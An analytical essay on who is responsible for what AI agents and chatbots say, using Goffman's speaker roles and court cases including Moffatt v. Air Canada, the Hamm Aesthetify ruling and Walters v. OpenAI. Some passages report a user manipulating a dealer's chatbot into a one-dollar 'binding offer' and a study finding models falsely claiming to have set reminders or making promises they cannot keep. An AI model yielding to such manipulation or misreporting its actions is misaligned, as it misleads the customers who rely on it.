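# Who answers for what an AI agent says: developer, deployer, user or model

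## Who speaks when an AI agent speaks

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program that generates text, to take steps towards a goal someone gave it. It can browse websites, answer customers, send emails, publish posts and place orders. It does nearly all of this in words, which can commit people to agreements or harm them. An email can accept an offer, and a post can falsely accuse a stranger. Those affected may then want an explanation, a correction, money or whatever the message promised. They could seek it from at least four parties: the company that trained the model, the business that put it into service, the person who set the task and, if the idea makes sense, the model itself.

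When a person says something, the natural rule is that the speaker answers for it, but "the speaker" covers several roles that different people can fill. Sociologists and linguists had terms for these roles decades before chatbots, and Erving Goffman's are the best known.

### Goffman's three roles

*Footing* (Goffman, 1979) examines how people shift their stance towards one another in the middle of talk. Its running example is a White House bill-signing at which President Nixon set aside the formalities to tease the reporter Helen Thomas about her appearance, and she responded with a pirouette. Goffman calls a person's alignment to an utterance their "footing". He thought "speaker" and "hearer" were too coarse to describe such shifts, so he divided each into more specific roles. *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981) reprints the essay and restates the roles in a chapter on radio announcers.

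Goffman calls the party that physically produces an utterance the *animator*, "the sounding box from which utterances come". An animator need not have opinions. He considered it a functional node in a communication system rather than a social role, and a loudspeaker or telephone can perform part of this function. So software can be an animator without philosophical difficulty.

The *author* is harder, partly because Goffman defined it in two ways. In the essay, it is "someone who has selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words that encode them. In the radio chapter, it is only the agent who composes or scripts the lines. The difference matters little for human speechwriters, who usually help choose both the sentiments and the words, but it matters for software because a person can supply the sentiment and leave all of the wording to a model. The narrower definition, under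 which an author selects the words wherever the sentiment came from, is more useful here.

The *principal* is the party whose position the words establish and who is "committed to what the words say". Goffman stressed that a principal is a person in some capacity more than a particular body or mind. A committee member who "changes hats" still animates and authors her own remarks, but the principal changes from, say, the treasurer to the parent of a pupil. He called the three roles together the "production format" of an utterance.

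In casual conversation, one person is the animator, author and principal. In politics, different people often fill these roles. When a president delivers a speech, the president is the animator and principal, and a speechwriter is the author. When a press secretary reads out a presidential statement that an aide drafted, the press secretary is the animator, the aide is the author, and the president is still the principal. *Using language*, by the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996), has nearly the same example, in which a spokeswoman reads a statement by the Secretary of State, though Clark calls the animator the "vocalizer" and the author the "formulator" to avoid confusion. If the statement turns out to be false, reporters want the Secretary to explain it, and hardly anyone pursues the aide who drafted it. Clark describes the convention behind this, in which everybody goes along with the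 pretence that speechwriters had no part in the speech.

Clark also discusses cases in which the principal is an institution, such as a drug company that words the warning on an aspirin bottle or a legislature that words a tax law. An individual may have composed the text, but Clark holds the institution ultimately responsible because it approved the wording as faithful to what it collectively intends. This step is called adoption, which means making someone else's words one's own, for example by signing them or reading them out, as a president does with a speechwriter's words. An AI agent can send an email that no one has adopted.

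A principal in Goffman's sense is sometimes a party that could not answer for anything. His radio announcer usually lets listeners suppose that he wrote his own script, and he speaks on behalf of the station, the sponsor, "right-thinking people" and Americans at large. A listener can complain to the station or the sponsor, but not to right-thinking people.

### Figures, relayers and spokespersons

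The word "I" refers to a character in the sentence, which Goffman called a *figure*. The figure is easy to confuse with the animator, who utters the words, but the two can be quite different. Someone who exclaims "I'm speechless!" depicts a speechless person but is not one. The difference is greater in quotation. Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann voices a remark that her husband Don made. Ann is the animator, while Don is the author of the remark and the main character of the story. Goodwin observes that the telling makes Don accountable for the phrase, although the voice is Ann's. Ann also takes a stance towards his having said it.

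Parents do something similar when they talk on behalf of dolls, teddy bears and toy robots, which Goffman added to the list in 1979. The toy is a figure, and the parent chooses its words, says them and is responsible for them. A business that gives its customer-service assistant a name and a cheerful personality has also created a figure. "I'm Ava, and I'm so sorry about that" depicts an apologetic person called Ava, but it leaves open who, if anyone, has apologised.

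Stephen Levinson's *Putting linguistics on a proper footing* (1988) argues that three roles are too few. It breaks them into simpler components, including who transmits a message, whose motive lies behind it and who gives it its form, and combines these into a longer list of roles. Two of these roles matter for AI agents. A *relayer* passes on a message whose motive and wording come from someone else. A *spokesperson* acts on someone else's motive but chooses the words, as a barrister does for a client. A press secretary is a relayer when reading out a prepared statement and a spokesperson when answering questions about it.

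If a relayer garbles a message, anyone can check it against the original text. A spokesperson has no original text, so when she promises too much, the president can say that she went further than he meant. Whether that excuse works depends on what he told her beforehand and what the audience had reason to think. An ordinary email program is a relayer, and so is the recording that tells people in a burning building where the fire escape is, because a person settled every word in advance. An AI agent told to "sort this out with my landlord" is much closer to a spokesperson.

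### Four parties and one email

Four parties recur in disputes about what AI agents write. The *developer* is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. The *deployer* is the business that offers an AI system to others through its own service. The *user* gives the agent its task, and may be a private person running their own agent. The *model* is the trained system that generates the words, considered here as a possible speaker. One company can be both developer and deployer. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and offers them to the public in its own app.

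Suppose a tenant uses an email assistant that a small software firm sells. The firm built it on a large developer's model. She types: "Tell my landlord the bedroom radiator is dead and get him to fix it this week." The assistant sends this from her address, and she does not see it first:

> Dear Mr Hobbs, I'm so sorry to trouble you. The radiator in the bedroom has stopped working. Could you arrange a repair this week? I'd be happy to share the cost if that helps. Kind regards, Helen

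The radiator, the repair and the deadline come from Helen. She selected those sentiments, and the model reworded them.

The apology at the start comes mostly from training. Developers first fit a model to a large body of text, then to worked examples of requests and good replies, and then adjust it with a score that reflects which of several replies people prefer. People make decisions at every stage. In his keynote *Wer spricht da?* ("Who is speaking there?"), the Potsdam computational linguist Schlangen (2026) lists some of them: which data count as clean, which example tasks to include, what the guidelines call a good answer, and who rates the replies. In one of his examples, from a public Anthropic dataset, a person asks the assistant for its favourite swear word, and raters preferred the reply in which the assistant says it hasn't thought about it to one that names a word. Thousands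 of small judgements like that make some phrasings likelier in every later conversation, including those between tenants and landlords, even if the raters never had such conversations in mind.

The deployer writes standing instructions, which the software adds to each request and the user normally does not see. Suppose the firm wrote, "Keep emails short and warm. Close with a constructive offer." Real instructions can govern single words. Schlangen quotes Anthropic's instructions to its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and to swear only if the user asks it to or swears a lot. The deployer also decides how the software picks among likely continuations and whether a filter checks the result before it goes out.

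That leaves the sentence "I'd be happy to share the cost if that helps". The model generated it the way it generates any text. It calculated how probable each possible next fragment was, the software picked one, and the cycle repeated until the email was complete. On another day, the same request might have produced an offer to be at home for the plumber. So who is the author of the sentence about the cost?

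The developer made polite concessions likely without knowing that Helen existed. The firm asked for an offer and left its content open. Helen asked for a repair. Each can truthfully deny having chosen the words, because the model selected them. Whether a model can assert anything is a separate question, but even if it can, it is an odd sort of author, because Helen cannot ask it next week what it had in mind. Once the landlord, Mr Hobbs, replies, he also helps to shape the wording. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) describes how speakers reshape a sentence as it emerges in response to what their hearers are doing. Similarly, an agent that handles the correspondence uses his reply as input for its next email on Helen's behalf.

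Schlangen concludes that identifiable actors make, sell and operate these systems, and that the meaning has several sources (individual, institutional and ideal) but a single carrier. That seems right about Helen's email. People were behind each of the conditions that produced its words, even though no human authored the particular sentence.

The principal looks much easier to find, but Helen fits only part of Goffman's description of one. The email says "I", comes from her address and carries her name, and Mr Hobbs will read it as her offer. Goffman described a principal as someone whose position the words establish, whose beliefs they report, and who is committed to what they say. A president reading a speechwriter's words normally meets all three conditions. To Mr Hobbs, the email establishes Helen's position, but it doesn't report anything she believes. When the plumber's bill arrives,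 the two of them will argue about whether it commits her.

### Three meanings of "principal"

When Goffman introduced the word "principal", he added "in the legalistic sense" in brackets, which is a little misleading. In agency law, a legal principal is the person on whose behalf and under whose control a legal agent acts, and a legal agent is a person who has agreed to act in that way. Goffman's principal is the person whose position the words put forward. A woman who speaks for herself is a principal in his sense without having a legal agent, and an employer can be the legal principal of a van driver who never speaks for the firm.

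AI companies have added another sense of "principal", which concerns whom a model should obey and how far. In the published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to. They include Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the model, and users.

Who counts as a principal for Helen's email depends on which of the three senses we use. In Goffman's sense, only Helen does. In the AI companies' sense, the developer, the software firm and Helen all do. In law, Helen looks like a principal, but the assistant is not a person and has agreed to nothing, so it may not be a legal agent and she may not be a legal principal. Mixing these senses makes it easy to argue badly. For example, the fact that a developer is one of a model's "principals" doesn't show whether an email expresses the developer's position. It is safest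 to use "principal" alone for Goffman's sense and "legal principal" for the law's.

### How linguists have applied the roles to chatbots

Since 2024, a few linguists have applied Goffman's roles to chatbot text. Most of this work covers cases where a person asks for a draft and then decides what to do with it.

*Når ChatGPT tager ordet* ("When ChatGPT takes the floor"; Larsen, 2024) reports interviews of about fifty minutes each with three people in Copenhagen, aged 28 to 33, who had used ChatGPT to write an email to a fictional recipient. Larsen treated ChatGPT as the author and the participants as principal and animator. When they talked about producing the email, the participants called ChatGPT a tool and the result their own. One reasoned that it would have written nothing without being told what to say. They had also corrected it, and two had found the drafts too apologetic or the excuses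 wrong for the recipient. When Larsen asked how they would feel about sending the email, they distanced themselves from it. One had approved everything but still doubted that the words were really their own.

This is thin evidence because there were only three participants, Larsen had told them to leave most of the content to ChatGPT, and no one had anything to answer for, since no real person would receive the email. Still, the participants were content to be the principal but uncomfortable about the authorship. They settled that discomfort by pointing to their approval, which Helen can't do because she has given none.

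*Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O’Driscoll and McGreal, 2026), the fullest recent application of Goffman's scheme, also bases its argument on approval. It renames Goffman's author the "designer", because in academic life "author" means both the person who words a paper and the person who takes responsibility for it. It also lets several parties share a role. When an AI system helps write a scholarly article, the human is the principal, the human and the AI share the role of designer, and the animators form a chain from the human at the keyboard through the chatbot's interface and the internet provider to the publisher.

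They call the later links "relaying animators" and argue that these can become additional principals when they exercise control over the text. Their best example is a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. On legal advice, the BBC cut a phrase about a corrupt president from the recording. Bregman was the only principal before the live audience, but they argue that the BBC shared the role in the broadcast. The same reasoning would apply to a deployer whose filter removes some sentences from a chatbot's output. Their example of the obscenity trial over *Lady Chatterley's Lover* is weaker. They cite the Crown's prosecution of Penguin Books, rather than the book's author, as a sign that society holds relaying animators to account. But the trial took place in 1960, thirty years after D. H. Lawrence died, and the offence was publishing. Penguin answered for putting the book on sale, which is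 different from answering for Lawrence's position.

For scholarship they conclude that accountability must stay with a human principal, and that the scholar keeps this role by deciding which AI text to keep, edit and stand behind. The scholar answers for the truth and originality of the claims, and the publisher for the soundness of its procedures. This is a sensible rule for journals, which already apply much of it. O'Driscoll and McGreal cite a 2025 review by Shen and colleagues, which found that 72 per cent of the vascular surgery journals reviewed had explicit policies on generative AI, all of which barred AI systems from authorship. But the rule depends on a human reading the text and deciding whether to stand behind it. A scholar has that chance before submitting a paper, whether or not she uses it well, but the user of an agent that sends its own emails may never have it.

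Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, studied video recordings of people using ChatGPT and found that they sometimes treated it as a human-like conversation partner and sometimes as a static document. Users may hold a chatbot itself responsible for a mistake when they treat it as a conversation partner, but hold whoever provides it responsible when they treat it as a document.

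### Four questions and a hypothesis

Later disputes become easier to compare if each one faces the same questions:

1. Who or what animated the words?
2. Who authored them, and which parties shared in that work?
3. Whose position did the words express?
4. Who had to answer for them, and how: by explaining, correcting, keeping to what they promised, or paying?

The hypothesis being tested is that the principal has to answer. It holds in ordinary human cases, where presidents answer for their speechwriters' phrases and drug companies for their labels. If it also holds for AI agents, the shared authorship of Helen's email has no practical importance. As the principal, Helen would have to either pay half the plumber's bill or write to Mr Hobbs and get out of the offer, and the developer and the software firm would not need to be involved.

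O'Driscoll and McGreal define the principal as the party whose position the words represent "and who is held accountable for it". This makes the hypothesis true by definition, because whoever answers for the words is the principal. Goffman comes close to the same definition when he writes about commitment. Testing the hypothesis properly requires answering the third question before looking at the fourth, based on what the recipient could see at the time: the name and address on the message, the logo on the page, and who "I" or "we" appeared to be.

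Separating the two questions shows that the hypothesis can fail in more than one way. The words may express a position that no party holds or appeared to hold. The principal may be too vague to answer for them, like the radio announcer's right-thinking people. Or somebody may answer for the words for a reason other than holding the position they express. Suppose Helen pays her half of the bill and then recovers it from the software firm, on the ground that no competent assistant should offer a user's money without asking her. The firm has then paid for what the assistant said about sharing the cost, but it is answering for how it built the assistant. It never took the position that Helen should share the cost, and Mr Hobbs never thought that it did.

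## The deployer sued: Air Canada's chatbot

A business whose website chatbot answers questions about its prices looks like an easy case for the hypothesis. The customer sees only the business behind the chatbot's words, so the business is the principal and should answer for them. In the best-known case of this kind, decided in British Columbia in February 2024, Air Canada denied that it was responsible for what its chatbot said.

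### What the chatbot answered

Christopher Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, set out the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer.

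The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the site's "Bereavement travel" page. That page gave the correct policy, which did not allow customers to claim the fare after they had travelled.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused to pay.

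### From a wrong answer to C$650.88

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by someone's careless false statement. It has five elements: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

Rivers found that the airline owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and a seller must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. The statement was misleading, as the airline's representative had admitted.

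The finding of carelessness is the weakest step in the tribunal's reasoning. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had tested it. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, mostly because it did not explain why customers should trust the "Bereavement travel" page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. He does not describe what reasonable care would have looked like, so a company could conclude that a wrong answer is itself enough to prove carelessness. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) similarly treats this ruling and a later German one as signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

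The same reasoning established reliance, since Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not. On loss, Moffatt said they would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into the reduced fares beforehand and pursued the refund afterwards.

Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement, not, in principle, to make the speaker keep its word. Rivers measured the loss as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the market value of the flights. He took that value to be C$380 each way, plus taxes and charges, because the airline had offered no other figure. The difference was C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (By his own figures the award is C$20 too low, because his total for the tickets was C$10 too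 low and his total for one of the reduced fares was C$10 too high.) Moffatt received roughly the refund the chatbot had described, but as compensation for Air Canada's carelessness.

### The airline's argument

By Rivers's account, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Writers on the case often report that the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity, but it was Rivers who observed that the argument "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and who called it "a remarkable submission". As worded, the argument would also have covered an employee on the telephone, so it reads more like an exclusion clause in a contract than a theory about machines. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the terms on which it sells domestic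 flights, but it never gave the tribunal the text, and Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. A better-prepared airline might have got further with that point.

Rivers answered the main argument by saying that the chatbot is interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. On this reasoning, nobody needs to ask who chose the chatbot's words, just as nobody asks which employee typed a static page. The chatbot resembles Clark's aspirin bottle, except that a drug company approves its label first, and perhaps nobody at Air Canada had seen the sentence that Moffatt read. Rivers does not discuss that difference.

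### What later rulings and regulators add

On its own, the decision carries little weight. Other courts need not follow it, the sum was small, and Air Canada sent an employee who left out most of the useful evidence. The Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine remarked that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court". The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called the decision an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools. It may be even less than that, because the wrong answer may have been a script that a person wrote. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline never described its system.

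The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a clearer example on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. The company's managing directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors without a specialist qualification. In April 2025 the chatbot said, when asked, that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Its answers to further questions included two specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has put the judgment online, sued under unfair competition law.

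Aesthetify gave reasons for the argument that Air Canada had left unexplained. It said that an outside firm had built, configured and trained the chatbot, using only Aesthetify's own web texts, which contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. It also said that the system worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer, and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. Finally, it argued that customers know AI makes mistakes.

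The judges were willing to assume that no human had decided on the individual answers, but held that this did not matter. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated a program that assembles contracts from customers' inputs as the conduct of the company behind it. Aesthetify had likewise decided to use the chatbot and could steer it, as the judges saw from the changes it made after the association's warning letter. The company had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist), and added a filter that suppressed the word in its replies. The chatbot was therefore a technical means of communicating with customers, not a third party whose wrongdoing the company had merely failed to prevent. The company also had to answer for its contractor. The judges thought that many consumers put particular trust in computer-generated answers,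 and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust.

The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The company also had to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. No patient had to show a loss. DLA Piper describes the two doctors as responsible, but the order is against their company.

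The judges gave the repair too much weight, because being able to suppress a known error doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen it. They reasoned that, in this case, people considering cosmetic procedures were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. That reasoning doesn't cover more unusual questions. The law firm Härting notes that a company can hardly foresee every response and will probably learn of a breach only from the faulty answer itself.

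The ruling may also be overturned. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that it was not final in June 2026 and that an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was allowed. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by then, although California has passed a law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reaches the same result by comparing AI agents to employees. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for the actions of both, even if another firm designed or provides the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before using it, to have experienced staff regularly review its exchanges with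 customers, and to change its prompts quickly when something goes wrong. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, though it shows what the regulator expects.

Rivers compared a chatbot to a web page, and the CMA compares an AI agent to an employee. Both comparisons make the company responsible, but they imply different standards of care. A company can proofread a web page before publishing it, but it has to train and supervise an employee because it can't check each answer in advance. The employee comparison fits a language model better because the model also composes its answers when customers ask.

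A Chinese court has declined to hold a developer to a promise its AI app made. In June 2025 a man asked the general-purpose app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to City News Service, the judges reasoned that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and so cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent. They also did not treat the promise as an expression of the developer's own intent. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, adds that the court classed the app as a service, not a product, so its provider is liable for errors only if it was at fault. Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed.

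The judges in Hangzhou, like Rivers, started from the idea that a chatbot is not a legal person, but they reached the opposite result. Much of the difference comes from the claims. Moffatt complained about false information on the airline's own fares, and a company can be careless with information without intending anything. A promise to pay requires someone who intends to be bound, or at least appears to. People also seem to have little reason to take an app's remarks about a university campus as a statement of its developer's policy.

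### Invented policies and coaxed offers

Customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, had a problem similar to Moffatt's in April 2025. They were being logged out when they switched between devices. One wrote to support and received an email from "Sam", quoted by eWeek, which said that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that customers cancelled their subscriptions before the cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit, acknowledged that a support bot had given an incorrect response, and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

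The customer had asked an ordinary question through the proper channel and received a plausible reply, so it was reasonable to believe the answer. A claim like Moffatt's would probably fail on damages, since someone who cancels a subscription because of a rule that doesn't exist has lost little money. Anysphere explained and corrected the error, and it lost customers.

The case of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, differed from Air Canada's because the user deliberately manipulated the chatbot. In December 2023 the dealer's website had a chatbot from the software firm Fullpath, labelled "powered by ChatGPT". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Chris Bakke instructed it to "agree with anything the customer says" and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Business Insider's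 *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) described the deal as not legally binding, and nobody seems to have tested that in court. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that the logs showed people working for hours to make the chatbot misbehave, mostly without success. Fullpath shut it down on that dealer's site.

Bakke could not reasonably have believed that the dealer was offering him a car for a dollar, because he had dictated the commitment himself. The Hamm judges expressly left cases like his open. The questions to Aesthetify's chatbot had been neutral, so they did not need to decide whether a company is responsible for false replies that a user provokes with slanted questions.

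Most disputes will fall somewhere between the Sam and Tahoe cases. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a Reddit post from February 2026 about a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to raise a discount to 80 per cent. The chatbot produced a code, which the shop's system rejected. The customer put the code in the comments of an order worth over £8,000 and paid a deposit, which the owner refunded. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally be bound by their chatbots' promises through apparent authority, a rule of agency law about what a business leads others to believe, but accepts that this customer's conduct makes the case more straightforward. The hour of haggling and the rejected code are good reasons to doubt that the owner had agreed to anything.

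A Canadian car owner, Zack Giacomelli, had a stronger case in 2026, because the offer he received would not have looked absurd to a seller. "Quinn", who dealt with him for the dealer BMW Toronto, offered C$27,162.79 for his used X3. The Autopian reports that Quinn also said his counteroffer of C$28,000 "sounds reasonable" and proposed that he come in that day to settle it. A sales consultant then told Giacomelli, who had not known it, that Quinn was an AI chatbot. According to the Miami Herald, the consultant also cut the offer to C$20,000. Quinn's original offer was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The Drive reports that a sales manager later explained that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake this debt for the price the dealer would pay. The dealer reinstated the offer after CBC News called, so no court had to decide the dispute.

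### Promises with nothing behind them

The chatbot Moffatt used misdescribed a refund that Air Canada could have paid. An agent can also promise something it has no way to do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that will not run again until the user writes. It calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or setup could carry it out. The agent may lack the tool, may not be running at the right time, or may be promising on behalf of a person it cannot instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back".

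The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, for instance to remember an allergy or to have someone call about a charge. They sent these to models in five setups. One had no tools, and one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling later actions, keeping a memory between conversations, or passing a case to human staff. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced 23,440 responses. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol separately.

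With no tools and no information about their setup, the four small models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. In 37.2 per cent they made an empty promise, and in 8.7 per cent they falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was lower, at 4.4 per cent, mostly because it said what it couldn't do. Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their failures to 14.8 per cent, but some replies still promised a reminder without setting one.

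A business should not expect half of its replies to be false. More than half of the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, and these drew the most failures. On requests taken from a collection of customer-support messages, the rate was 12.0 per cent. The researchers' automatic checker also flagged some honest replies, and correcting for all such disagreements with human annotators would lower the 45.9 per cent figure to 31.5. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.

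| Fix | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can and cannot do after replying | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also order it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A business's own configuration of its chatbot decides whether the chatbot's promises can be kept. Because the business chose the tools, it can work out before any customer uses the chatbot that a promised callback will never come. The customer sees only an assurance on the company's website and has no reason to doubt it. If the customer then misses a deadline while waiting, most of Moffatt's five elements are met. A company would struggle to show reasonable care if it never gave its chatbot a short paragraph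 of facts about the chatbot's limits.

One legal difficulty remains because a misrepresentation is normally a false statement about how things are, while a promise concerns the future. "Our team has been notified" is false as soon as it appears. "Someone will call you back" is a promise, but a claimant could argue that it implies the company has some way of arranging the call, and that this implication was false when the message appeared.

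### The four questions applied

Software on Air Canada's website displayed the words that Moffatt read, but it is unknown who or what wrote them, because the airline did not disclose how its chatbot composed answers and Rivers did not need to know. In Hamm, the model chose the words within limits set by the company and its contractor. In Watsonville, the customer wrote some of the chatbot's words.

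From what Moffatt could see, the chatbot's answer was Air Canada's position. It appeared on the airline's site and began by describing what "Air Canada offers". The linked page gave the airline's real policy, which was the opposite, so a single principal had put forward two incompatible positions. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt for the wrong one. It had already explained the error by email and promised to correct the chatbot.

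The party held liable was the principal, as the hypothesis predicts, but Rivers gave a different reason. He held the airline liable because it ran the website and had been careless. Under his test, Air Canada might have avoided liability by proving that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly, though it would still have been the principal. The Hamm judges relied on the company's control over the chatbot, which concerns how the words were produced more than whose position they expressed.

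The principal matters most when deciding reasonable reliance, meaning whether this customer could sensibly take the words as the company's position. Moffatt could, and so could the Cursor customer who wrote to Sam. Bakke knew that the dealer had taken no such position, because he had told the chatbot what to say.

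## The developer sued: defamation by ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews

Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about the airline's own fares, but when ChatGPT or Google's search page falsely accuses somebody of a crime, the injured person is usually not in the conversation. They have not relied on the answer, and may learn of the accusation only when a customer cancels an order. Their claim is for defamation, normally against the developer, because OpenAI and Google offer their models to the public themselves and are therefore deployers too.

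### What the injured person has to prove

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. The person suing must show that somebody published the statement, which in law means only communicating it to at least one person other than its victim. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists the other elements under her state's law: the statement must be defamatory and refer to the person suing, the reader must understand that it is defamatory, and it must cause injury.

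American law also requires fault, and how much depends on who is suing. A private person must usually show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The standard dates from a 1964 Supreme Court decision, and it must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil cases.

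These rules developed around newspapers, where a reporter writes a story and an editor decides to print it. Both can testify about what they believed, but nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's reply before the user does.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the group's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. Riehl kept trying until it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, described as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host who speaks for the foundation on the East Coast.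 He had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the complaint, established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason allowed the claim to proceed without giving reasons. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

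One was that the reply did not state "actual facts" about Walters. Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood. Riehl had just learned that ChatGPT couldn't open the link, and it had told him that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, which was before the lawsuit. He had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. Cason added that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

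This reasoning gives OpenAI's general warnings more weight than they deserve. In a brief that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins an accusation with "Now this may not be true, but…". The comparison is fair for the terms of use. A notice that any answer might be wrong doesn't help a reader pick out the wrong one, and most people who read that a named man is in court for embezzlement will think less of him. The warnings in Riehl's conversation are much better evidence for OpenAI, because they concerned the document he was asking about. Law professor Eric Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers alone were enough, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

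Walters never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so they could not limit his rights the way they limit a customer's. They mattered as evidence of what Riehl understood and of the care OpenAI had taken, which bore on whether it was at fault.

Cason also found no fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut this. He argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would invent things. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. She also held that Walters, whose show reaches 1.2 million listeners in each quarter-hour, was a public figure on gun rights. He therefore had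 to show actual malice, and his failure to show negligence meant he could not show that either.

The burden of proof explains much of the difference from Air Canada's case. Air Canada offered no evidence about how it had built or tested its chatbot, and the tribunal counted this against the airline. In Georgia, the gap was in the claimant's evidence. Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company of its size more or less sets that practice. A claimant with an expert could challenge that standard, but few people with a few thousand dollars' worth of harm could afford one.

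The last ground was that the reply had not harmed Walters, as he admitted under oath. Georgia law allows punitive damages only to someone who has first asked for a correction, which he had not done.

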